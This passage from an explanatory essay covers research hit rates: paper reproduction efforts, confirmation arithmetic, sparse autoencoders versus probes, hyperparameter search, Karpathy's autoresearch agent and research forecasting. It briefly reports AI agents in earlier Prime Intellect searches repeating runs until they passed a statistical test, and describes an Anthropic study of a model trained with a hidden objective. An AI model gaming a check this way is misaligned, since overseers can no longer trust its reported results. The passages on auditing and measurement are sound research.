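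In a much larger effort, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, volunteers used coding agents to check papers from ICML, another leading conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. About 23% had at least one claim that someone contested or reported to be false. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some claims reported to be false turned out not to be.

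SAI, a company that reviews research, focused on the 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks out of nearly 24,000 submissions, and used agents to rerun their experiments. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, SAI completed reruns of 105 papers. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only eight. Another Chinese article, 程浅's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), gives the same two counts, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share of papers above the 80% threshold is therefore 7.6% or 8.7%, depending on which denominator is right.

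Many of the claims that SAI failed to reproduce were never properly tested. SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper. This rose to between 42% and 50% when it left out experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or didn't have the hardware for. Four papers relied on models that their owners had since withdrawn. SAI estimated that the median cost of a complete rerun was about $8,900, but that rerunning 17 of the papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million.

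Reading code takes fewer resources than running it. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system look for the code behind the results in 100 papers (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). Authors had released code for 87 of the papers, but the system found code for every result it traced in only eight. Machine learning researchers checked a sample of the discrepancies it reported and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial. An incomplete code release makes a result much harder to check, though it doesn't mean the result is false.

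### How much to believe a positive result

A standard formula shows why so many published successes can fail later even if nobody has cheated. Let *p* now be the share of tested ideas that really work, whether or not a test shows it. A test's *power* is the chance that it detects an idea that works, and its *false-positive rate* is the chance that it passes an idea that doesn't. Then

share of positive results that are true = *p* × power / (*p* × power + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

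Suppose a field tests 1,000 ideas and 5% of them work. If its tests have 80% power, they detect 40 of the 50 ideas that work. If they have a 5% false-positive rate, they also give false positives for about 48 of the 950 that don't. That makes about 88 positive results, of which only about 46% are true.

If another team independently retests all 88 with the same power and false-positive rate, about 32 of the good ideas will pass again, but only two or three of the bad ones will. The share of passing ideas that are good rises to 93%. Retesting adds only 88 tests to the original 1,000, so it is well worth doing unless each retest takes far more resources than a first test. The main drawback is losing eight good ideas that fail the second test.

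| Share of tested ideas that work | True share after one positive test | True share after a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

Each positive result multiplies the odds that an idea works by the ratio of the test's power to its false-positive rate, which is 16 here. Confirmation is therefore most necessary for groups that test unlikely ideas, though a single positive result is often enough for a group that tests only ideas likely to work.

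This calculation assumes that the two tests go wrong independently. If a badly tuned baseline lets 30% of bad ideas pass, only about 12% of positive results are true. A second team that copies the same baseline will pass most of the same bad ideas, so its agreement adds very little evidence. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues learned more by adding new baselines than they could have by repeating the original comparisons many times.

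### Sparse autoencoders

A similar question about baselines arose in alignment research. Researchers would like to know what a language model is representing internally when it produces an answer. Individual neurons don't reveal this well, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to untangle them. It takes the model's internal activity at some point, a list of numbers *x*, and rebuilds it from a few items in a large learned dictionary of features. In a common version, training minimises

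‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*fᵢ*|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activity, *fᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* is active, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. If all goes well, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a particular city.

In October 2023 Anthropic showed that people found the features of a very small language model much easier to interpret than its neurons. In May 2024 it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it enough, the model claimed to be the bridge. Others seemed related to deception and flattery. These early results excited researchers, who hoped to use such features to detect dangerous intentions inside a model, or even remove them.

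Up to this point, the method had counted as a success because people could interpret the features and changing them had sensible effects. Neither result showed that the method was better than existing tools at a practical task.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In March 2025 the team reported the results of testing the method on a practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen in training.

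The baseline was a linear probe, a detector that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. Researchers train it on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The probe did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar requests, where detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did noticeably worse. The team wondered whether its autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation. Training some on chat data closed about half the gap. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders less priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

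Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar result earlier in 2025, when they compared the two approaches on 113 datasets. These included cases with little data or wrong labels, where sparse autoencoders might have had an advantage. Adding sparse autoencoders to a researcher's existing tools didn't consistently improve results. Two members of the Google DeepMind team coauthored the study, so the confirmation wasn't fully independent, but the range of datasets makes it unlikely that one unusual task explains the negative results.

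One engineer could probably have made a rough comparison of linear probes and sparse autoencoders earlier, in a couple of weeks and for a tiny fraction of what Gemma Scope cost. Small sparse autoencoders existed from late 2023, and a linear probe trains in minutes once the researcher has recorded the model's activity. A bad result would have given laboratories a reason to repeat the practical test at each new autoencoder size before committing so much computing power to the next one. It wouldn't have been conclusive, because supporters could reasonably have replied that larger autoencoders would do better.

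Defenders of sparse autoencoders say that detecting harmful requests was the wrong use for them. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a known concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and so might find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Peng and colleagues made this argument in June 2025, recommending sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. This matters for alignment because the most worrying behaviour in a future model may be one that no researcher has thought of.

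Discoveries are hard to score. Anthropic tried in March 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, with sparse autoencoders among their tools, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. This suggests that access to a model's internals or its data helps, but the successful teams had too many advantages for the result to show how much the autoencoders contributed. A fairer test would give two groups of teams the same access and let only one group use autoencoders.

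Google DeepMind continued some work on the method, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. On this evidence, sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring a model and generating hypotheses, but a probe is a better starting point for a researcher who already knows what to detect. Sparse autoencoders could plausibly help find unknown dangers, but this needs to be tested against strong baselines, such as a capable language model that reads the training data and looks for anything suspicious.

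### The failures that nobody publishes

Google DeepMind's report was unusual because a leading team said publicly that its own favoured method had produced disappointing results. Most failures stay private, and the filtering that Karl and colleagues described can badly distort a hit rate.

In the earlier example, 1,000 tests produced 88 positive results. If only those 88 are published and another team retests them, about 39% pass again, including a few bad ideas that pass both times by chance. Only one in 20 of the ideas originally tested works, but readers might conclude that roughly two in five do, because they don't see the other 912 tests.

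Unpublished failures also make the published successes less trustworthy. Denny Britz, who writes about machine learning, compares a published result to a winning lottery ticket whose owner doesn't mention the hundred losing ones. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a bad idea, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 40%. If the paper describes only the version that passed, readers will assume the false-positive rate was 5% instead of 40%. Britz says that to deal with this, some hedge funds log every time a team checks a strategy against the test data and discount the team's results accordingly.

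Researchers also have trouble publishing the faults they find in other people's papers. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a track for such work at the main conferences, because researchers waste time building on flawed papers. The track would help with published errors, but it wouldn't reveal the ideas that researchers tried once and abandoned.

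The 19 Transformer changes that Zhao and colleagues tested had already passed this selection. For nearly all of them, the inventors had reported a gain over a standard model, but at most two met the stricter standard at 1.2 billion parameters. An untested idea for improving the Transformer probably has worse odds.

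## Hyperparameter search and Karpathy's autoresearch

Researchers rarely publish everything they tried, but a hyperparameter search automatically records every setting it tries. A search program looks for good values for hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, by training the same kind of model many times with different settings. It scores each version on validation data, which isn't used in training.

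Each setting tests a very small idea, for example that doubling the learning rate will lower the error. The log is an unusually clean record of many such tests because it includes the failures and the program scores every trial by the same measure.

We still can't learn much about research ideas from the hit rate in such a log. Trying a new setting usually means changing one number in code that already works, so implementation errors are much rarer than with a new method. Hyperparameter search is also *outcome-gradable*, which means a computed score shows whether an attempt succeeded. By contrast, a researcher with a new way to detect deception in a model first has to work out what would count as detecting it.

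### Sixty random trials

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that choosing hyperparameter settings at random usually works better than grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. Suppose a researcher has two hyperparameters to set and time for nine trials, and only one of the two, the learning rate, matters. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates three times each, while nine random trials test nine different ones.

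Bergstra and Bengio compared grid search and random search on eight image datasets, using neural networks that other researchers had tuned with grids of about 100 trials. Random searches of eight trials did as well or better. Only one to four of the seven hyperparameters made much difference on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but which of the others mattered depended on the dataset, so no single small grid would have suited them all. When the search also included ways of preprocessing the images, many of which made the results worse, it took 32 random trials to beat the grids consistently.

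Experts could still beat random search. Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with experts who combined grid search with their own judgement, on a more complicated kind of network with 32 hyperparameters. Random search tied with the experts on four of seven datasets, won on one and lost on two.

A popular rule is that 60 random trials are enough to find a good hyperparameter setting, meaning one among the best 5% in the range that the researcher is searching. Each trial has a 5% chance of finding such a setting, so the chance that at least one of the 60 does is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%. This chance is the same for two hyperparameters or 200. Finding one of the best 1% with the same confidence takes 299 trials.

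This works because every search range has a best 5%, even if those settings are all bad. If every learning rate in the range is far too high, 60 trials will reliably find one of the least bad. A set of research ideas, however, may contain no success at all, for example when they all rely on the same false premise.

### Stopping bad trials early

Random search gives every setting a full training run, even those that do badly from the start. Successive halving stops the worst runs early and uses the saved compute to train the rest for longer. The original version drops half the settings in each round. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that keeps the best third and triples the budget of each remaining setting, where one unit of budget could be one pass through the training data.

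| Round | Settings | Units for each setting | Units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search uses 405 units, while training all 81 settings fully would use 6,561. With 405 units, a researcher could fully train only five random settings, which would have a 23% chance of including one of the best 5%, compared with 98% for a set of 81.

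But a good setting has to survive the first cut, which comes after one eighty-first of a full training run. A low learning rate, for example, often makes slow progress at first but reaches a lower error in the end. Li, Jamieson and colleagues show that two settings can be told apart reliably only once each one's error differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final errors. If the final errors will be 3.0% and 3.4%, each error has to be within 0.2 percentage points of its final value. Early results are therefore most misleading when training converges slowly or the best settings are nearly tied.

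Nobody knows in advance how early it is safe to drop settings, so Hyperband, the method the paper introduces, runs five versions of the search. They range from one that starts with 81 settings and one unit each to one that trains five settings in full. In recognising handwritten digits, the best version started with 27 settings and three units each. Hyperband did nearly as well, though it used about five times as much computation as a single version. On two of three harder image datasets, the version that dropped settings earliest did best.

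Research groups do something similar when they try an idea on a toy problem before running a large experiment. The large experiment will probably expose a bad idea that passed the toy test, as happened when HybridNorm failed to train at 3 billion parameters, but nobody finds out when the toy test rejects a good idea. A group can estimate how often it rejects good ideas by fully testing a few rejected ones chosen at random.

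### Unequal tuning budgets

A researcher's tuning budget is the number of settings they try for a method before reporting its best result. Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good, meaning that random settings of each have the same distribution of scores. The researcher tries 50 settings of the new method and five of the baseline, then compares the best result from each. Each of the 55 trials is equally likely to score highest, so the new method has a 50/55 chance of winning, or about 91%.

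This needn't be dishonest, because people naturally spend more time getting their own method to work than they spend on its rival. But it can badly skew the comparison, as it did when new optimisers were tested against a poorly tuned AdamW.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) suggested that researchers report the expected best score from *n* trials, for every *n* up to the number they ran. Readers could then compare two methods at the same number of trials and see whether the better method depends on that number. Suppose method A scores 75% with any setting, while method B scores 80% with one setting in 20 and 70% with the rest. With five trials, B's expected best score is about 72%, so A is the better choice. B's expected best score passes A's at 14 trials and reaches 79.5% at 60.

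Dodge and colleagues also worked backwards from published results to estimate the budgets behind them. In one case, the baselines had been tuned too little. In another, the researchers had used about 18 days of computing on one graphics chip (GPU) without reporting it. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues later proved that the formula for the expected best score was biased, usually downwards, and supplied an unbiased one. The advice to report results by budget still seems right.

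Giving two methods the same number of tuning trials doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because the older method's default settings may already reflect years of tuning by other people. But an AI agent can now tune a small baseline overnight, so researchers have much less excuse for leaving it untuned.

### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small project in which an AI agent runs this kind of search by itself. The agent can change the training code as well as the hyperparameters. It works on a version of nanochat, Karpathy's compact code for training small language models.

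According to Garry's List, a website about technology and politics, the project has three important files. The first is fixed, and it prepares the data and measures the score. The second contains the model and the training procedure, which the agent edits. In the third, a person writes instructions for the agent. The agent makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score has improved, and otherwise goes back to the previous version before trying something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

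The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on. A lower score means the model predicts the text better. Because training time is fixed, a change that slows each step has to make up for it with more improvement per step.

Karpathy's reported results give quite different hit rates:

| Search | Changes tried | Successes | Hit rate |
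|---|---|---|---|
| Chart published with the code | 83 | 15 kept | 18% |
| Larger nanochat model on eight GPUs | 276 | 29 kept | 10.5% |
| 12-layer nanochat model, about two days | About 700 | About 20 improvements | About 3% |

Garry's List relays the first two results, and Fortune (2026) reported the third.

### Why 10% became 3%

The two figures probably differ mainly because the searches defined success differently. In the search with 276 trials, a success was a change that the agent kept, which required only one good five-minute run. The 20 or so changes in the larger search had to meet a stricter standard. The gu-log blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that their benefits added up when Karpathy combined them, and that they also helped a model with 24 layers.

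Luck alone would produce some kept changes. Suppose none of the 276 changes had any effect and scores varied only by chance. The first change would have a one in two chance of beating the original score, the second a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of new records is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/277 ≈ 5.2

So about five of the 29 kept changes could be flukes. Luck can't easily explain all 29, but it could explain more than five, because each real improvement sets a new baseline that later changes can beat by chance.

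Some of the changes that a search keeps may even do harm. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run similar searches, removed components from its agents' recipes one at a time. Its most thorough round, which also retuned some hyperparameters, cut about 20 training steps from the record, because some of the components had been making the recipe worse.

Improvements also get harder to find as a search goes on, because the agent compares each change with the best version so far and is likely to try the most promising changes first. This could explain why the success rate was 18% after 83 trials and 10.5% after 276, though these were different searches. It would lower the rate but not the number of successes, so if the counts of 29 and then 20 successes came from the same search, someone must have dropped or merged some of the kept changes.

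The lower rate is more useful for planning. At that rate, one in 35 attempts produces an improvement worth carrying over to a larger model, or about one every three hours with five-minute runs.

### What the twenty changes were worth

Karpathy tracks how long eight H100 chips take to train a nanochat model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a combined score on 22 language tasks. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the changes the agent found on the 12-layer model carried over easily to a 24-layer model. On 9 March 2026 they cut the training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That averages about half a percent for each of the 20 changes.

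Six days earlier, switching the training dataset to ClimbMix had saved more than three times as much, cutting the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a contributor found that ClimbMix worked. The agent in the public version of autoresearch couldn't have found this improvement, because it isn't allowed to change the data.

A hit rate counts the dataset and a slightly better learning rate as one success each. A research group with a low hit rate can therefore still do better than one with a high hit rate if its rare successes are big enough.

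### Is it only tuning?

One commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, complained that most of the excitement about autoresearch was over reinvented hyperparameter tuning. Karpathy called this wrong and short-sighted, because the agent learns from each experiment, can use tools and can change the code in any way. But Karpathy, who had briefly considered naming the project "autotune", conceded that the agent seemed to default to something like tuning without more specific instructions.

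Another commenter answered that what the agent had done mattered more than what it could do in theory. The commenter argued that Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that use past results to predict which settings to try next, would have found most of the agent's changes much faster.

Karpathy's best counterexample came from a second round of experiments, which cut training time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, a project where people compete to train a small model quickly. Besides doing a lot of tuning, the agent wrote code for new architectural features, some of which helped. This was clearly more than tuning, though the agent drew on ideas that people had already collected.

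In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the criticism directly. They ran nine search methods on the autoresearch task, some with several language models. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and they repeated each search three times. The ordinary tuning methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, while some agents could edit the whole training file. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

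| Method | Best bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.991 |
| Agent limited to the 14 hyperparameters (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 0.9768 |
| Tuning algorithm combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, effectively tied with TPE, because the gap between them was far smaller than the variation between repeated searches. So the critics were largely right about this task, since an agent free to rewrite the training code did no better than a standard algorithm adjusting 14 numbers. However, the agents in this study couldn't look anything up, whereas Karpathy's second round succeeded partly because the agent could read about other people's work.

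The best method combined a standard algorithm called CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES chose most of the settings, and the language model could replace its suggestion in 30% of trials. In one case, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 pieces of text at a time, and the model changed this to 64, which suits the hardware better. But when the smaller Qwen model handled 80% of trials, the combination did worse than CMA-ES alone.

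These results also show a limit of the 60-trial rule. Random search ran an average of 568 trials, many of which ended early because they ran out of memory. That many trials have a 99.7% chance of including at least one of the best 1% of settings. Yet TPE improved on the original score by almost four times as much as random search did, so most of the available gain must have been in a region much smaller than that 1%.

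The study also offers a comparison for Karpathy's 10.5%. In one run that combined CMA-ES with a language model, 24 of 275 trials (9%) set a new best score. That run only adjusted hyperparameters, so keeping about one change in ten is not evidence that an agent is doing more than hyperparameter tuning.

### Fitting the score

Every trial in a search uses the same validation text. After hundreds of trials, some of the changes the agent keeps may help only with that text, the five-minute limit or the particular chip. A commenter on Hacker News asked Karpathy whether the improvements were broadly useful or "just industrialized overfitting", and someone else replied that machine learning researchers basically do this anyway.

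Karpathy had himself noted that a change to the start of the learning-rate schedule helped in one session but not in another. A particular random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, didn't help there either. Any earlier gain from the seed was luck, because no seed is inherently better than another.

In the nanochat record, the larger model did better on CORE with the changes that Karpathy carried over, even though the agent had been searching for a lower validation score on a small model. Five identical runs averaged 0.269, compared with 0.257 for seven runs of the previous version. Averages are necessary because CORE is noisy. The seven earlier runs ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell below the GPT-2 score they were supposed to beat. However, all of these runs used one code base, and Narang and colleagues found that improvements can look better within one code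 base than they do elsewhere.

Five-minute runs carry the same risk as the early rounds of successive halving. One commenter gave the example of a numerical shortcut that speeds up the first five minutes of training but adds noise that later stops the model from improving. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, suggested extending promising runs and occasionally giving rejected changes a longer run. Retesting the 29 kept changes, with five more runs each on new seeds, would take only about 12 hours.

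### Later searches

Other people soon used the same approach with more hardware. SkyPilot, a project that makes software for running jobs on many computers, gave an agent 16 GPUs. The agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. It tested 10 to 13 combinations of changes at once, rather than one change at a time as it had with one GPU, and this showed how changes affected each other. It also started screening ideas on H100 chips and confirming the winners on faster H200s. This was a sensible use of scarce hardware, but a faster chip can do more training in a five-minute run, so the agent had to compare scores only between runs on the same kind of chip.

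The approach also works outside machine learning when a computer can check the results. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a version of it on Liquid, the company's software for generating web pages. The agent had a set of tests to run and the goal of improving Liquid's speed, and its changes made Liquid 53% faster.

Matching years of human work is a harder test for agents. The nanoGPT speedruns are public competitions to train a small language model to a fixed validation error as quickly as possible. When METR (2026) compared agents with people on a speedrun, it classified improvements by their depth and origin, and counted tuning as shallow. In another comparison, run by the company Intology, agents recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months. The agents mostly tuned hyperparameters, according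 to the news aggregator backlist.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports much better results on a speedrun that counts training steps. The company ran 153 searches with 18 models, giving each search eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

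To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with seeds it couldn't change. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance only about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect introduced these rules because agents in earlier searches had repeated runs until they passed the statistical test.

Fable 5 and Opus 5 led even when Prime Intellect compared models after the same number of experiments, so their advantage did not come only from running more. Nearly all the models found similar winning ideas, but the stronger models were better at testing them. They repeated borderline experiments with three seeds, and used eight only when the idea looked promising enough. They also retested rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

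Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or treated their own crash as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Two agents that start with the same ideas can therefore have very different hit rates.

The ranking is uncertain. Two searches by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, or 8% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. Prime Intellect usually started at least three searches per model and continued the most promising, so the published figures are the best of several attempts, and a model with more attempts has an advantage.

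None of the 153 searches produced a fundamentally new method. All the successful ingredients resembled already published techniques. Prime Intellect was surprised by this because the models seemed to understand the methods deeply. It couldn't tell whether the cause was the speedrun or a real limit of the models.

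## Expert judgement of ideas before and after they are carried out

An agent that gets a score every five minutes can try most of its ideas. When one test takes a researcher several weeks, choosing the right ideas matters much more. If experts could reliably pick the good ones in advance, even a group that runs five tests a year might find an idea that works.

### Forty-three ideas, about 100 hours each

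*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts can judge ideas in advance. It compared experts' scores for written proposals with scores for the same ideas after other researchers had carried them out. The ideas came from the team's earlier study, in which experts and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics including coding, mathematics, social bias and safety.

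Sixty-six researchers agreed to carry out an idea and 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Each researcher named their preferred topics, and the team gave them a random idea on one of those topics so that they couldn't pick the ideas that looked best. The team didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 113 hours on a human idea and 94 on an AI idea, then handed in their code and a four-page paper. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so each test cost about $2,700 in pay alone.

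Fifty-eight expert reviewers then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
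| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four criteria as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. None of the differences between finished projects is statistically significant when each idea counts once. When each review counts separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every criterion except novelty. However, reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the first analysis is safer.

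Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas after the ideas were carried out, and the difference is significant on every criterion. For effectiveness, the AI ideas fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas by 0.05. The study therefore gives good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

These average scores don't show what share of the projects were hits. On the review form, an overall score of 6 meant just good enough for a major AI conference. The paper reproduces eight of the projects, chosen at random, and the best of them averaged 5.3. None of the eight was a hit by that standard, but a sample this small can't rule out a hit rate of 30%.

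The most important result for screening is that the ideas that scored best as proposals mostly didn't do best when someone tried them. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, someone who always chose the higher-rated of two proposals would have picked the better project about 55% of the time for AI ideas and 51% for human ones. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few ideas. The true correlation for AI ideas could plausibly be as high as 0.5, which would mean choosing correctly two times in three.

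### Why the scores moved

Si and colleagues found that the researchers made about three changes per idea to both AI and human ideas, all to experimental details. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the researchers made the AI ideas worse by changing them.

In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers saved time and money by using automatic scoring instead of recruiting people to judge a model's output, as the ideas had proposed. One was "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", which was meant to adapt a model's answers to different cultures. A reviewer of the proposal had thought that the planned analysis with native speakers "could be a major contribution". The finished project used a language model as the judge, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. But leaving out all six ideas made almost no difference to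 the overall results.

The better explanation is that reviewers of finished projects had more information. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed large improvements. Reviewers of finished projects could see the actual results. They also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. Some of these faults were probably visible in the proposals, so a reviewer who checked the metrics and baselines first might have predicted the results better.

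This doesn't fully explain why human ideas kept their scores. The language model may have been better at making a weak idea sound promising. Li and Chen found a similar problem in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). They took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with an untested rewrite. A judge that saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs.

### Forecasting which idea will win

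When reviewers score a proposal out of 10, the score reflects their taste as well as their forecast of how well the idea will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked the narrower question of which of two ideas would do better on a given set of benchmarks. For example, the ideas might be two jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), and the winner is the one that succeeds more often.

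The team recruited 25 experts in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about as good as guessing. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards by their score on the same questions, averaged 60%. The team's own system combined a search for relevant papers with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. It got 29 right (64.4%). Guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but the system also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time.

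All of these pairs came from published papers, which usually report that their new method wins. A forecaster could therefore score well by learning to recognise the new method. Wen, Si and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea won, which makes this explanation less likely. They also tested it on 33 unpublished ideas, each of which had taken researchers about 103 hours to carry out. It correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline for 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the evidence that the system can forecast unpublished ideas is weak.

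Later work has made forecasters smaller, but not clearly more accurate. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% on the paper's own test, and GPT-5 scored 61.1%. A model got credit only if it picked the better idea in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. On the test set from Wen, Si and colleagues, the best version of the small model scored 67.5%, below the earlier system's 77%.

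More recent general models can forecast fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of these models how 269 ideas would change the scores on eight small machine learning tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results, which is roughly equivalent to picking the better of two ideas 75% of the time. But the team had requested that half of the ideas worsen the score, which may have made the direction easier to guess than in real research. Accuracy also varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another.

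*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. AI agents read recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five, and ranked each set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. In 38% of cases, the top-ranked experiment was the one that AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment that the agent had written down first did about as well, so ranking may have added nothing to the order in which the agents thought of the experiments.

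### What screening accuracy is worth

Suppose a share *p* of a group's ideas would work. The group draws two ideas at random and tests the one that the screener prefers. If the screener picks the good idea with probability *a* whenever exactly one of the two is good, then

hit rate among tested ideas = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*

The first term covers pairs in which both ideas are good, so either choice is a hit. With *p* = 5%, the hit rate rises from 5% to 6.4% if *a* = 65%, and to 7.4% if *a* = 75%.

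Screening is more useful when the group has many ideas for each test it can run. The last column of this table shows the hit rate if the group ranks a large set of ideas and tests only the top tenth. The calculation assumes that the screener's scores for good and bad ideas follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Screener's accuracy on pairs | Tests the better of two | Tests the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
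| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 5% |
| 65% | 6.4% | 11% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 17% |
| 84% | 8.2% | 25% |
| 100% | 9.8% | 50% |

So a screener that is right 65% of the time can help as much as doubling the number of tests, and one that is right 75% of the time can help more than tripling it. Screening also makes positive results more likely to be true. With the power and false-positive rate used earlier, 46% of positive results are true when 5% of tested ideas work, and 66% when 11% do.

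The drawback is that the group needs ten ideas for every test, and the 65% screener rejects 78% of the good ones. That is reasonable for an AI agent that can write ideas with almost no effort. Screening helps a theorist much less if they have six ideas and time to test five.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured the benefit of screening candidate solutions before running them. They gave an AI agent 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 machine learning tasks. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate solutions, and a language model chose which one to run. With this screening, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the average score that it otherwise reached in 24. DeepScientist, a system that generated about 5,000 ideas and had 21 successes, also screens ideas automatically.

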